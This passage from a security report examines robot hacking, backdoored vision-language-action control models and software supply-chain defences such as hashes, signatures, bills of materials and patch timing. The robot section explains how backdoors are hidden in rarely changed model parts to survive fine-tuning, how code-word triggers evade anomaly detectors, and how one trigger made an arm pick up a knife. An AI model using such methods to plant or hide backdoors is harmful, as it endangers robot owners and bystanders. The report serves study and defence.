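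These disclosures don't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than its competitors'. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Few independent researchers can buy and dismantle a humanoid that its maker supplies only to selected factories, so similar flaws in those robots could go unnoticed for longer.

### Whether an attack could spread between robots

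Makris and Finisterre describe UniPwn as "wormable", meaning an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Paganini reports the same claim about UniBLEed. The mechanism is plausible because every robot has the Bluetooth radio needed to attack its neighbours.

Whether an infection keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of other robots that each infected robot goes on to infect:

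$$R=n\,v\,p$$

Here n is the number of uninfected robots that come within range, v is the share of them that are vulnerable, and p is the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot succeeds. The infection tends to die out if R is below 1. Suppose a warehouse has 30 robots within range of one another, half of them are vulnerable, and 40% of attacks succeed. The first infected robot would infect about six others, and they would soon reach most of the remaining vulnerable robots. If a university has only one robot, n is 0, however weak the robot's security is.

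Laflamme tested his technique on two robots in the same room. The test is evidence that p is above zero, at least under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show what n or v would be in places where people use these robots. Bluetooth's short range would make it hard for an infection to leave a building unless somebody moved an infected robot or carried the attack on another device.

The two attacks also differ in how easily Unitree could interrupt them. A robot infected through UniPwn already had the keys to attack any other vulnerable unit, whereas a UniBLEed attacker had to request the key to each new target from Unitree's cloud. Once Unitree added the ownership check, attackers could no longer get keys to other people's robots this way, even though the robots' firmware was still flawed. By the time Laflamme published UniBLEed, it was therefore much less able to spread from one owner's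 robots to another's.

Some risk remains within a single owner's fleet. If a company registered all its robots to one account, an intruder who stole that account's login might still be able to get all their keys. The network attack didn't depend on the cloud check, so an infected robot might be able to use it against others on the same Wi-Fi network. Laflamme's published results don't include such a test.

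None of the reports on UniPwn or UniBLEed describes an infection spreading among robots in ordinary use. Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* refers to exploitation "in the wild", but attributes it to demonstrations by security researchers, not criminal attacks on owners. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because most owners cannot inspect their robot's firmware and might not notice an infection that didn't change how the robot moved.

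An attacker who wanted to control many robots might do better to attack the maker's cloud. In a 2025 talk for the German hackers' association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a cloud management flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Such an attack can reach robots in different cities without having to spread from one robot to another. It is also easier for the maker to stop, because one fix to the cloud protects every robot.

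It is unclear how many robots such an attack could reach. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, Unitree says its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only with the user's permission. However, Mayoral-Vilches found that a G1 had persistent connections to outside servers.

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network, which limits attacks through the cloud and the office network, and to switch off Bluetooth, which blocks the route that UniPwn used. But he says owners may have to hack their own robots to secure them properly, which few buyers of a finished product would know how to do.

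## Robots: hidden behaviour in models that control movement

An attacker who publishes a backdoored control model doesn't need a connection to the robot, unlike one who takes it over through Bluetooth or the cloud, because the owner installs the model. The trigger then only has to appear in view of the robot's camera, and it can be an ordinary object such as a blue mug.

### How developers build a control model

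*VLA Foundry* (2026), which presents tools for training vision-language-action models, explains that developers usually train a language model, extend it to handle pictures, and then teach it to control a robot. They can skip the first two stages by downloading a finished vision-language model. One of the models in *VLA Foundry* starts from Qwen3-VL, the model family in which Briglia and colleagues planted an architectural backdoor.

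In the finished model, a vision encoder converts the camera image into lists of numbers, and a small projector translates these into the format the language model uses. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements. For a typical arm, each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Some designs have no separate action head, and the language model outputs movements as tokens, much as it outputs text.

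OpenVLA, a public control model with 7 billion weights, works this way. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes where its parts came from.

| Part | Supplier | What is public about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoders SigLIP and DINOv2 | Google and Meta | No details |
| Language model Llama 2 | Meta | No details |
| Prismatic, which joins these parts into a vision-language model | A research group | About 1 million samples from open datasets |
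| Robot demonstrations | Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled by many laboratories | 970,000 demonstrations |

Other control models use the same parts. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (2024) lists SigLIP in SpatialVLA, CogACT and HybridVLA, and Llama 2 in CogACT and HybridVLA. A robot maker comparing these models would therefore be comparing products that are not fully independent.

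The robot's owner usually trains the model further. Staff guide the arm through its new tasks, record the camera images and movements, and fine-tune the model on these demonstrations, perhaps with some that strangers have shared on a hub. The final model can contain weights from several organisations and have been trained on recordings from dozens of laboratories. It isn't clear whether a backdoor planted only in the vision encoder would survive all the later training. In the experiments below, researchers planted backdoors in a complete model or while adapting it to a task.

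### A backdoor in the parts that change least

In early 2026, *Inject Once Survive Later* presented INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive the owner's fine-tuning. The attacker controls a general-purpose model before its release but can't see the owner's data or change the model afterwards.

The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. Their simplest measure was the average change per weight:

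$$D_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\left|\theta^{\text{after}}_{i,p}-\theta^{\text{before}}_{i,p}\right|$$

Here N is the number of weights in part i, and θ is each weight's value before or after fine-tuning. Two further measures accounted for how strongly each weight affected the model's errors and how much the part's internal activity shifted. The vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that reads the robot's joint positions. This is plausible, because a model that already recognises cups and understands instructions mostly has to learn how a particular arm moves.

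The researchers then recorded demonstrations in which a trigger object was present and the robot moved wrongly. They trained only the stable parts of the model on a mixture of these and normal demonstrations. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations of new tasks, as an honest owner would.

How well the backdoor survived the owner's fine-tuning depended heavily on its placement. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, attack success after fine-tuning averaged 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts of the model, 42.2% with it spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the parts that change most. *ATAAT* (2026) gives a similar explanation: clean training hardly updates weights that new tasks barely use, so it doesn't overwrite a backdoor stored there.

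The next table shows results after clean fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks in each setting. The middle columns show how often the robot completed its task.

| Model and setting | Clean model | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 96% | 95% | 3% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 97% | 91% | 8% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
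| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulation | 43% | 41% | 1% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 29% | 28% | 5% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

BadVLA, the older method in the last column, first trains the vision part so that pictures with the trigger produce very different internal numbers from pictures without it. It then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns to handle the numbers that the trigger produces, so the arm gradually drifts off course when the trigger appears.

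The low scores for BadVLA are surprising because its backdoor sits in the vision part of the model, which the INFUSE paper found to be stable. *BadVLA* (2025) also reported attack success of 71% to 100% after fine-tuning on new tasks. The two papers may have fine-tuned differently, for example by freezing different parts.

There is stronger evidence that INFUSE itself survives clean fine-tuning. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack and its clean fine-tuning stage on the same simulator. With the trigger present, the poisoned model failed all 500 attempts on each of four sets of tasks.

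### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate in these experiments measures how much the trigger stops the robot from doing its job:

$$\text{attack success}=\min\left(1,\;\left(1-\frac{A_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{A_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{none}}}\right)$$

A is the attacked model's task completion rate and C is the clean model's, each measured with the trigger present or absent. The first factor is high if the attacked model fails when the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score if the attacked model also does badly without the trigger, because an owner would notice that.

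On LIBERO-Goal, one of the four sets of simulated tasks, the clean model succeeded 95.5% of the time with or without the trigger object. The INFUSE model succeeded 94.0% of the time without it and 5.0% with it:

$$\left(1-\frac{5.0}{95.5}\right)\times\frac{94.0}{95.5}\approx0.948\times0.984\approx0.933$$

The attack success rate was therefore 93.3%.

Low attack success rates can be misleading. The formula compares the attacked model with a clean one, so a general drop in performance can look like a working backdoor. One model, with the backdoor in the parts that change most, completed 76.0% of its tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no damage, but the formula still gives an attack success rate of 15.3%.

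The 79.8% rate for the real arm is correct by the formula, but it makes the trigger's effect sound larger than it was. The arm had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel or put them in a box, and even the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time. The trigger lowered the INFUSE model's success rate from 28.3% to 5.3%. In 100 attempts, it would spoil about 23 that would otherwise have worked, while about 72 would have failed anyway.

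### Failing at a task and causing harm

An attack counts as successful if the robot fails at its task, whether its arm freezes in place or hits a bystander. The attack success rate therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous failures, such as dropping a glass, from harmless ones.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack made a robot fail at its original task and how often it made the robot complete the attacker's task. The trigger, a blue cup, was meant to make a real robot arm abandon its instructions and put the cup on a white plate. In 80 trials with the trigger, the arm failed at its original task 72 times (90%) but completed the attacker's task 46 times (57.5%). The gap was wider for GoBA, an earlier method with the same kind of goal. On one set of simulated tasks, GoBA made the robot fail at its original task 94.2% of the time and complete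 the attacker's task 35.6% of the time.

In simulation, the arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, whichever attack method the researchers used. The weaker attacks tended to fail later, when the arm had to let go of the object or set it down properly. Making a robot reach for something is apparently much easier than making it finish a multi-step task. Even so, a robot could hurt someone just by reaching for the wrong thing.

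*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, gives the clearest demonstration of physical danger. The researchers told a robot arm to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant was on the table as the trigger, the arm instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. This is one demonstration, with no figure for how often the attack would work, but it shows that an attacker can aim for something more dangerous than a failed task.

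### A backdoor with an off switch

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) made a robot's response to a trigger depend on the wording of its instructions. In one version, the model acts wrongly if the arm starts in a certain position and the instruction contains a code word. A second code word makes it behave normally from the same starting position. Another version also requires a pattern in the camera image.

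The researchers poisoned 20% of the demonstrations used to fine-tune SmolVLA, a small control model. Half of the poisoned demonstrations paired the starting position with the first code word and wrong movements. The other half paired the same position with the second code word and correct movements, so the model had to learn that the word determines the movements.

On recordings from two real manipulation tasks, the attacks succeeded 63% to 71% of the time with the first code word and never with the second. On the larger OpenVLA model, in the LIBERO simulation, they succeeded 24% to 50% of the time with the first code word and at most 3% with the second.

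These percentages measure something different from INFUSE's. For the main results, the researchers took 100 recorded moments and checked whether the first movement the model predicted was close to the attacker's chosen one, without needing a robot to carry it out. They also filmed a real arm veering away from an object and then behaving normally, but they had scripted those movements.

The backdoor partly avoided detection. A program that looks for unusual movements flagged 1% to 18% of the triggered ones, compared with 96% to 98% for an earlier backdoor that had no off switch. Two other tests caught both backdoors on the real recordings. One replayed the same triggered input, and the other compared the overall pattern of movements with and without the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble running either test.

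It is unclear how much an attacker would gain from the off switch, because the backdoor is already supposed to stay inactive without the first code word. Someone who can insert words into a robot's instructions may also have simpler ways to misuse the robot.

### Poisoned commands in ROS 2

Some robots use an ordinary language model instead of a vision-language-action model. The user types an instruction, the language model converts it into a structured command, and ROS 2 passes the command to the motors. For a small wheeled robot, the command might contain a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration.

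Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested what happens when the owner of such a robot downloads a malicious LoRA add-on for its language model. They trained the add-ons on about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", and the attacker wanted the robot to turn left whatever the user had asked for.

Researchers first poisoned the model's reasoning, the plain-language step before the command. The trigger changed the reasoning as intended, but when the model then wrote the command, it usually followed the user's original instruction, so the robot moved correctly. When the researchers poisoned the structured commands directly, the attack succeeded about 83% of the time on average across four language models, and the models still handled more than 93% of clean instructions correctly. The researchers tried the attack both in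 simulation and on a real toy-sized car.

The robot's communication software would accept these commands because they are in the right format and come from the right program. ROS 2's security extension would let them through for the same reason. However, an owner might discover this backdoor by accident, since people naturally say "robot car", so a careful attacker would choose a rarer phrase.

As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second language model check whether each command matched the user's instruction. The check reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, but it increased the time from instruction to movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds. This delay might be acceptable for a robot that runs occasional errands, but it would be too slow for checking every movement of an arm like the one Huang and colleagues used, which carried out 20 actions per second.

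### Whether clean fine-tuning makes a downloaded model safe

An owner might reasonably expect their own training to wash out whatever a stranger put in a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. The owner's demonstrations contain no trigger and no harmful movements.
2. Fine-tuning on them substantially changes the weights that hold the backdoor.
3. Changing those weights in this way removes the robot's response to the trigger.
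4. The fine-tuned model is therefore safe.

INFUSE contradicts the second premise. The owner's training mostly changes the action head, while the backdoor sits in parts that barely change. When a backdoor was placed in the parts that change most, training nearly removed it, so training does protect owners against careless attackers. But an attacker can measure which parts are stable before choosing where to hide the backdoor, and an owner can't tell from the outside which kind of attacker they face.

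The third premise is doubtful too, because clean demonstrations never include the trigger. Huang and colleagues continued training one of their simulated backdoored models on clean data. The robot completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time before this training, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Its success at ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the decline on the attacker's task may reflect a less capable robot.

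Even the first premise can fail if the owner uses other people's recordings. In an experiment with the real arm, Huang and colleagues used only two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. But they controlled the training and designed it to protect the backdoor, so a stranger who could only upload two recordings would probably have much less success.

One reason not to be too alarmed is that the attacker has to get people to adopt the model. A copied name may have helped the fake Privacy Filter attract users, but a company choosing a model for an expensive robot would probably look more carefully than someone trying out a free tool. An attack through a publisher's hijacked account would be harder to guard against.

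The evidence also comes from a small number of tasks and robots. INFUSE's real-world test used one type of arm and three tabletop tasks, with fixed triggers. The trigger might work less often in a warehouse, where the light changes and objects partly hide one another. The sticky note that Le Roux and colleagues tested on face recognition became much less reliable when conditions changed. But INFUSE worked on three different control models, so it doesn't seem to depend on a quirk of one design.

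The best protection against serious injury is probably a safety controller that limits the arm's speed, force and working area, whatever movements the model outputs. The success rates above don't account for such limits. The limits wouldn't stop every kind of harm, because an arm could still pick up a knife slowly and gently within its permitted area. Limits on force are also less useful for a robot whose job is to lift heavy boxes near people.

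### Defences tested on robot models

Degrading the camera image does little to stop the attack, because the trigger, a blue mug, remains recognisable in a poor picture. INFUSE's attack success on LIBERO was still 87.5% under the heaviest image compression tested and 91.5% under the heaviest random noise.

Another defence resets the parts of the model that have changed most from a clean version. In the INFUSE researchers' own test, resetting a fifth of the parts left attack success at 90.4%. Fu and colleagues reset the same proportion and got attack success down to an average of 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% to 98.9% depending on the tasks. They measured each model against its own performance without the trigger, so the two averages aren't exactly comparable. Their version also needs a clean copy of the original model, and an owner who had one could use that copy instead.

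Fu and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes suspicious units from the network. With no trigger present, the pruned model failed all 500 attempts on one set of tasks.

Their own defence, TrustVLA, leaves the model unchanged and monitors it while it runs. The owner first records the model's internal activity on some clean runs. If the activity later looks abnormal, TrustVLA covers small regions of the camera image one at a time until covering one brings the activity back to normal. It then paints over that region with something that resembles the surroundings and lets the robot continue. If it can't find such a region, it reports a problem instead of attempting a repair.

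In simulation, this lowered INFUSE's average attack success from 100% to 2.2% and BadVLA's to 7.0%, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. On a real arm with a BadVLA backdoor, the results were more mixed:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

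TrustVLA is the most promising of these defences, partly because the owner doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the model. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which a robot maker that runs the model on its own servers might not provide. It also works only on triggers that occupy a small, visible part of the image, because it paints over them. It can't remove a trigger such as the arm's starting position or a phrase in the instructions, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that it would withstand a backdoor designed to evade it.

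## What hashes, signatures, inventories and scans can show

A hash can show that a model or package is the same file that others have examined. A digital signature shows who approved the file, and a signed build record describes how its maker produced it. Only scans, tests and inspection give evidence about how the file behaves, and for learned backdoors that evidence is often weak.

Proof that a release came from its developer does not show that the release is safe. After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) hoped its new release system would make users confident that releases were "safe and from us". The October release came from LiteLLM's own system but stole passwords.

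### Hashes and fixed versions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ (a 78-digit number) attempts.

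A hash is only as trustworthy as its source, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash listed beside it. The user therefore needs to record the hash when they examine the file, or get it from somewhere else. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier package releases and 20 container images with its public source code and published their hashes. Dholakia and Jaff report that another company, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions.

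Pinning means telling an installer to use one particular version instead of the newest. The protection depends on how the user identifies the version. In March, the attackers moved nearly all the GitHub version labels on Trivy's component and, according to SOCRadar, all seven on a related one, so pinning to a label gave very little protection. A project that had specified the commit hash, which identifies the exact source code, would have kept getting the old code.

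Versions on PyPI are harder to tamper with. Since 2015, PyPI has refused any file name that has been used before, even if the original file has been deleted (Stufft, 2015, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*). But one release can contain several files, such as one for Windows and one for Mac, and publishers could add more at any time. An intruder with a publisher's credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that people had used safely for years. Installers choose the file that best suits the machine, so even a user who had pinned that version might have received the new file. Pinning the hash as well would have prevented this.

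PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports a change, merged on 8 July, that closes most of this gap by blocking new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap, but thought this was only because attackers hadn't noticed it.

The main objection was that some projects add files late to support new versions of Python. Over about a year, 1,295 projects did so at least 14 days after a release, according to a database count in the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* But when PyPI checked the top 15,000 packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 that late. Those projects can publish a new version instead.

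The rule wouldn't have stopped either LiteLLM attack, since both used new versions. PyPI also advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because their tools have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

Models can also be pinned. A Hugging Face user can request one exact commit of a repository, which fixes the conversation template and configuration along with the weights. The attackers offered clean files in November and altered the templates later, but a user who had pinned the clean commit would not have received the altered ones. Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash, so they can only repeat their tests and look for changes.

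### Signatures on packages and models

To sign a file m, a publisher calculates its hash H(m) and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature s:

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},H(m)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Check}\big(k_{\text{public}},H(m),s\big)\in\{\text{valid},\text{invalid}\}$$

The check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different private key.

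A model is usually a folder of files, so signing only the weights would leave the other files unprotected. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a model-signing tool that hashes every file in the folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Altering any of the files, including the conversation template, then invalidates the signature.

Publishers also have to keep a private key secret for years. The OpenSSF tool can avoid this by using Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher proves their identity by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for only a few minutes, that links this identity to a temporary key. The tool signs the model and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

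The user has to check the signer's identity as well as the signature. Whoever ran the Open-OSS account could have signed the fake Privacy Filter under their own identity, and the signature would have been valid. Only a user who checked that the signer was OpenAI would have detected the fraud from the signature.

In March, LiteLLM had not yet begun signing its container images. The attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, so a required signature would have exposed them unless the signing key was stored with the credentials they stole. In October, a signature did not help because the attacker made LiteLLM's system sign the malware.

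LiteLLM used to sign with one permanent key. It advised users to fetch the public half from a fixed commit, because a version label could be moved if its protection failed. LiteLLM replaced that key on 23 October and switched to Sigstore's temporary keys in November. There is now no permanent signing key to steal, but an attacker who controlled the release system could still use that system to sign.

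Signatures protect only the people who check them, and the model-loading code that Nguyen, Le and Babar studied suggests that few users do.

### Build records and short-lived credentials

A signed build record, often called provenance, links the hash of a finished file to the source code and instructions that produced the file. The build system creates and signs the record automatically. A user can then set a rule that accepts a package only if it came from a particular repository.

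Such a rule could have stopped the October container images. According to Help Net Security, their build records listed the lookalike Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program comparing the two names would catch the extra hyphen, which a person might overlook. The attacker had owner access to the genuine repository and could have got around the rule by putting the malware there, but then anyone reading the public source code could have seen it.

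The attacker also used a third engineer's account to delete the release job logs, which left investigators with less evidence. A copy of the build record in a public log outside LiteLLM's control would have survived.

Build records are less useful for models than for other software. They can list the base model, dataset and training program, but a user usually can't confirm them by repeating the training. Rebuilding a carefully prepared software package produces a file with the same hash, but training a model twice usually produces slightly different weights, because training involves random choices and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. Repeating the training of a large model would also cost far too much.

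Short-lived credentials guard against credential theft. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The package's owner specifies on PyPI which automated job may publish. When the job runs, it presents a signed statement of its identity, and PyPI gives it a credential that expires within minutes.

This leaves no permanent credential for a program like the poisoned Trivy to find. But if Trivy ran inside the publishing job, it could request a new credential itself, so it also matters that LiteLLM moved its security scans out of that job. In October the attacker controlled the publishing job, and PyPI had no reason to refuse it a credential.

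Dholakia also announced permanent Docker version labels, so nobody could redirect an old label to new code. This didn't help in October either, because the attacker published under a new version number, and a label such as "latest" has to be updated with every release.

### What a bill of materials contains

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that programs can search. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both formats initially covered software. An entry for a software package typically gives its name, version, supplier and hash.

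Both formats now cover models and datasets. CycloneDX lets a supplier attach a model card stating the model's task, design, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX has separate fields for models and datasets. The dataset fields include size, collection method, known biases and whether the data contains sensitive personal information. SPDX can also record which datasets a model was trained on. Most of these fields are optional, so a supplier can produce a valid file that contains little of this information.

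A short inventory for a hypothetical face recognition door might look like this:

| Component and version | Supplier | Hash | Origin or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal firmware 5.1 | Seller's brand | Recorded | Another manufacturer, named |
| Face detector 2.0 | Specialist firm | Recorded | Fine-tuned from a named public model |
| Liveness model 3.4 | Specialist firm | Recorded | Private photographs, no details |
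| Embedding model, fixed commit | Publisher on a hub | Recorded before and after changes | Named public dataset; vendor retrained the last layer |
| Matching program 1.8 | System vendor | Recorded | 140 packages, listed separately |
| Remote maintenance | Installer's subcontractor | No file to hash | Can log in to the terminal |

From the first entry, the owner would know to watch for warnings about the original manufacturer. Smartec's customers needed to know this when Kaspersky found flaws in ZKTeco's terminals. The entry for the embedding model would help an owner who wanted to compare it with a second model, since the comparison works poorly if both come from the same source. The liveness entry leaves an important gap, but the owner can at least see it and ask about it.

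Inventories are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. On 11 May 2026, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and of two Python packages on PyPI, including one from the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's maintainers could tell users that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package. A company without a list of its dependencies would have had to search every machine for the malicious versions.

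Inventories do much less to prevent a fast attack than to find its victims. Openwall (2026) circulated an advisory about the March LiteLLM releases at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. PyPI had already quarantined the package by then. A program comparing inventories with published warnings could have found victims that afternoon, but it couldn't have warned them in time.

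Inventories of AI systems often appear to be incomplete. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes AI-specific bills of materials as still emerging. Even in their study of open-source projects, Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace every indirect dependency. The gaps are larger for models such as OpenVLA, whose main parts came without details of their training data.

### Six cases compared

The table assumes that the user performs each check. "Approved hash" means the hash of a version that the user or someone they trust has examined.

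| Case | Approved hash | Signature | Signed build record | Scan or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Privacy Filter | Helps if it comes from OpenAI | Helps if the user requires OpenAI's | Helps if the user requires OpenAI's source | Can find the malicious loader |
| LiteLLM, March | Keeps the user on a clean version | Helps if the signing key is stored separately | Helps, because the release system didn't build these files | Can find the malicious code |
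| LiteLLM, October | Keeps the user on a clean version | No help: LiteLLM's system signed it | Helps if the user requires the exact repository | Can find the malicious code |
| Poisoned dataset | Detects only later changes | No help if the publisher signs the poisoned data | Shows where the data came from | Often misses subtle poison |
| Backdoored face model | Detects only later changes | No help if the supplier signs the backdoored model | May reveal an unexpected base model | Finds some kinds of backdoor |
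| Altered Unitree update | Helps if the robot gets the hash securely | Blocks files that Unitree hasn't signed | Adds little | Few owners can do it |

Hashes can stop one kind of data poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web address on a dataset's list. If the list includes a hash for each picture, a developer can discard any picture that no longer matches. This will also discard harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed. The hashes don't help if the pictures were already poisoned when somebody made the list.

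The supplier of the face model may be dishonest or may have unknowingly used a poisoned dataset. Either way, the hash and signature are valid even though the model lets the wrong person in. They do make a test more useful, because the owner can confirm that the model installed at the door is the one the laboratory tested.

Encrypting an update limits who can read it, while signing it shows who approved it. The key that decrypted Unitree's updates could also be used to encrypt altered ones, whereas a public key for checking signatures can't be used to sign anything.

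Even if Unitree signed its updates, an attacker could install an old one that has a valid signature but contains a known flaw. To prevent this, the robot also has to store its current version number and reject older versions.

### Fixing versions and installing patches quickly

Pinning a version protects users from malicious new releases, but it also keeps any flaws that a new release would fix. A company that kept the same versions of LiteLLM and Transformers throughout 2026 would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March and 21 October, but it would also have missed Hugging Face's 4 March fix for the configuration flaw in Transformers. The public warning about that flaw came 81 days after the fix.

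| Company's rule | Gets the Transformers fix | Malicious LiteLLM releases |
|---|---|---|
| Install the newest versions once a day | By 5 March | About an 11% risk in March and 7% in October |
| Wait three days after each release | About 7 March | Avoided |
| Update on the first day of each quarter | 1 April | Avoided |
| Keep pinned versions until a public warning | 24 May | Avoided |

The percentages are for a company that installs at a random time of day, and are based on PyPI's figures of 152 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October. A company whose automated tests reinstall everything each hour would almost certainly have been hit both times. Waiting three days, the kind of cooldown PyPI recommends, delays the fix far less than the last two rules do.

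GitHub has reached a similar conclusion, and its automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, which it considers long enough to outlast most such attacks, according to SecurityWeek. The October case supports that view. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes. It stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that, so the waiting period has to cover removal as well as discovery. Three days is ample for malware detected this quickly, but would do little against a carefully hidden backdoor that nobody noticed for months.

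The case for patching faster has become stronger, though. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI agents to quickly work out a flaw from its public fix. If attackers need one day to build an attack, a user who waits three days to install the fix is exposed for two. LiteLLM plans to release fixes for its most severe flaws early through a private registry. This would protect customers with access, but everyone else would wait longer for the fix, and someone with early access might leak it.

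Dependabot lets security updates through without a delay. This is sensible, but the exemption should depend on a warning from somebody other than the publisher's account. Otherwise an attacker who hijacked the account could describe their malware as an urgent security fix. Without any warning, the three-day rule in the table would also have treated the Transformers fix as an ordinary update.

Pinning also has to cover everything a product installs. LiteLLM warned in March that people might have received the bad version through another package that depended on LiteLLM. Its own container image, which pinned its dependencies, was not affected. In October, a company that had pinned an earlier image by hash would have kept that image.

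### Limiting the damage when checks fail

Some bad components will pass every check, so it matters what they can access. An isolated process that loads a model should be able to read the model's files and return answers, but it rarely needs the internet or passwords. These limits hinder password theft, but they don't stop a backdoor in the model from changing its answers.

In both LiteLLM attacks, a program could reach long-lived credentials with far more privileges than it needed. A restricted credential that expired daily would have given the October attacker much less access.

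The same reasoning applies to face recognition systems and robots. A face recognition terminal needs to send an "open" signal for one door, but it doesn't need access to the payroll system. A robot's control model needs to propose movements, and a separate controller can block those that are too fast or forceful.

Reverting to an earlier version can be difficult. The October malware ran whenever Python started, so even checking for it with Python's normal installer could run it again. LiteLLM therefore advised victims to delete the files by other means and preferably rebuild the whole environment, according to IT-Administrator. Stolen credentials also need replacing. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling all its tokens.

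An owner can find out beforehand whether reverting to an earlier version would work. An office that switches to a new embedding model needs to keep the old embeddings for a while, because the old model can't use the new ones. A warehouse can store the previous control model and check that the robot still works with it. Firmware is harder to revert, because a robot that rejects old updates for security reasons may also reject the last one that worked. The maker can solve this by signing a new release that contains the older software, but the owner has to wait for that release.

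### What the allied guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend bills of materials for software and AI, hashes and signatures for data and models, and a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. They advise organisations to test outside data on isolated systems before using it, and to give software only the permissions it needs. For hardware, they recommend signed drivers and firmware, and a startup process that checks them. They also recommend a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain.

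According to the guidance, a hash or signature doesn't reveal changes made before publication, and the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify.

It gives less detail on how to carry out its advice. The main text doesn't name a format for bills of materials or say which fields a buyer should require, so a supplier could follow the advice with a list that leaves out the training data. It tells organisations to keep software patched, but doesn't discuss a waiting period or what to do when the patch itself is malicious. Its advice to use trusted and reputable sources is reasonable, but LiteLLM would have counted as one just before each attack.

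Some of the agencies' advice on models is also too optimistic. They suggest performance tests as a way to notice poisoning, but a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged. They list fine-tuning among the techniques that can reduce some malicious changes. It can reduce carelessly made backdoors, but not INFUSE, which was designed to survive it.

The agencies let each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. For a small company with one face recognition door, it probably makes sense to start by restricting what the terminal can reach and asking the seller how it authenticates updates. Both steps are cheap and help whether the flaw is accidental or planted. A detailed bill of materials is also worth requesting, but only if somebody at the company will compare it with new warnings.

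## Suppliers, country of origin and legal duties

Supplier risk is the possibility that a supplier will observe, change or withdraw a component after selling it, with no outside attacker involved. A component can pass every check and still leave its supplier with access to the customer's system.

Nearly every supplier of a connected product has some of this power, because repairs and updates depend on it, so the ability to do harm is poor evidence of intent. But a buyer who waits for evidence of intent may not get it until after the harm is done.

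### What Unitree's G1 transmitted

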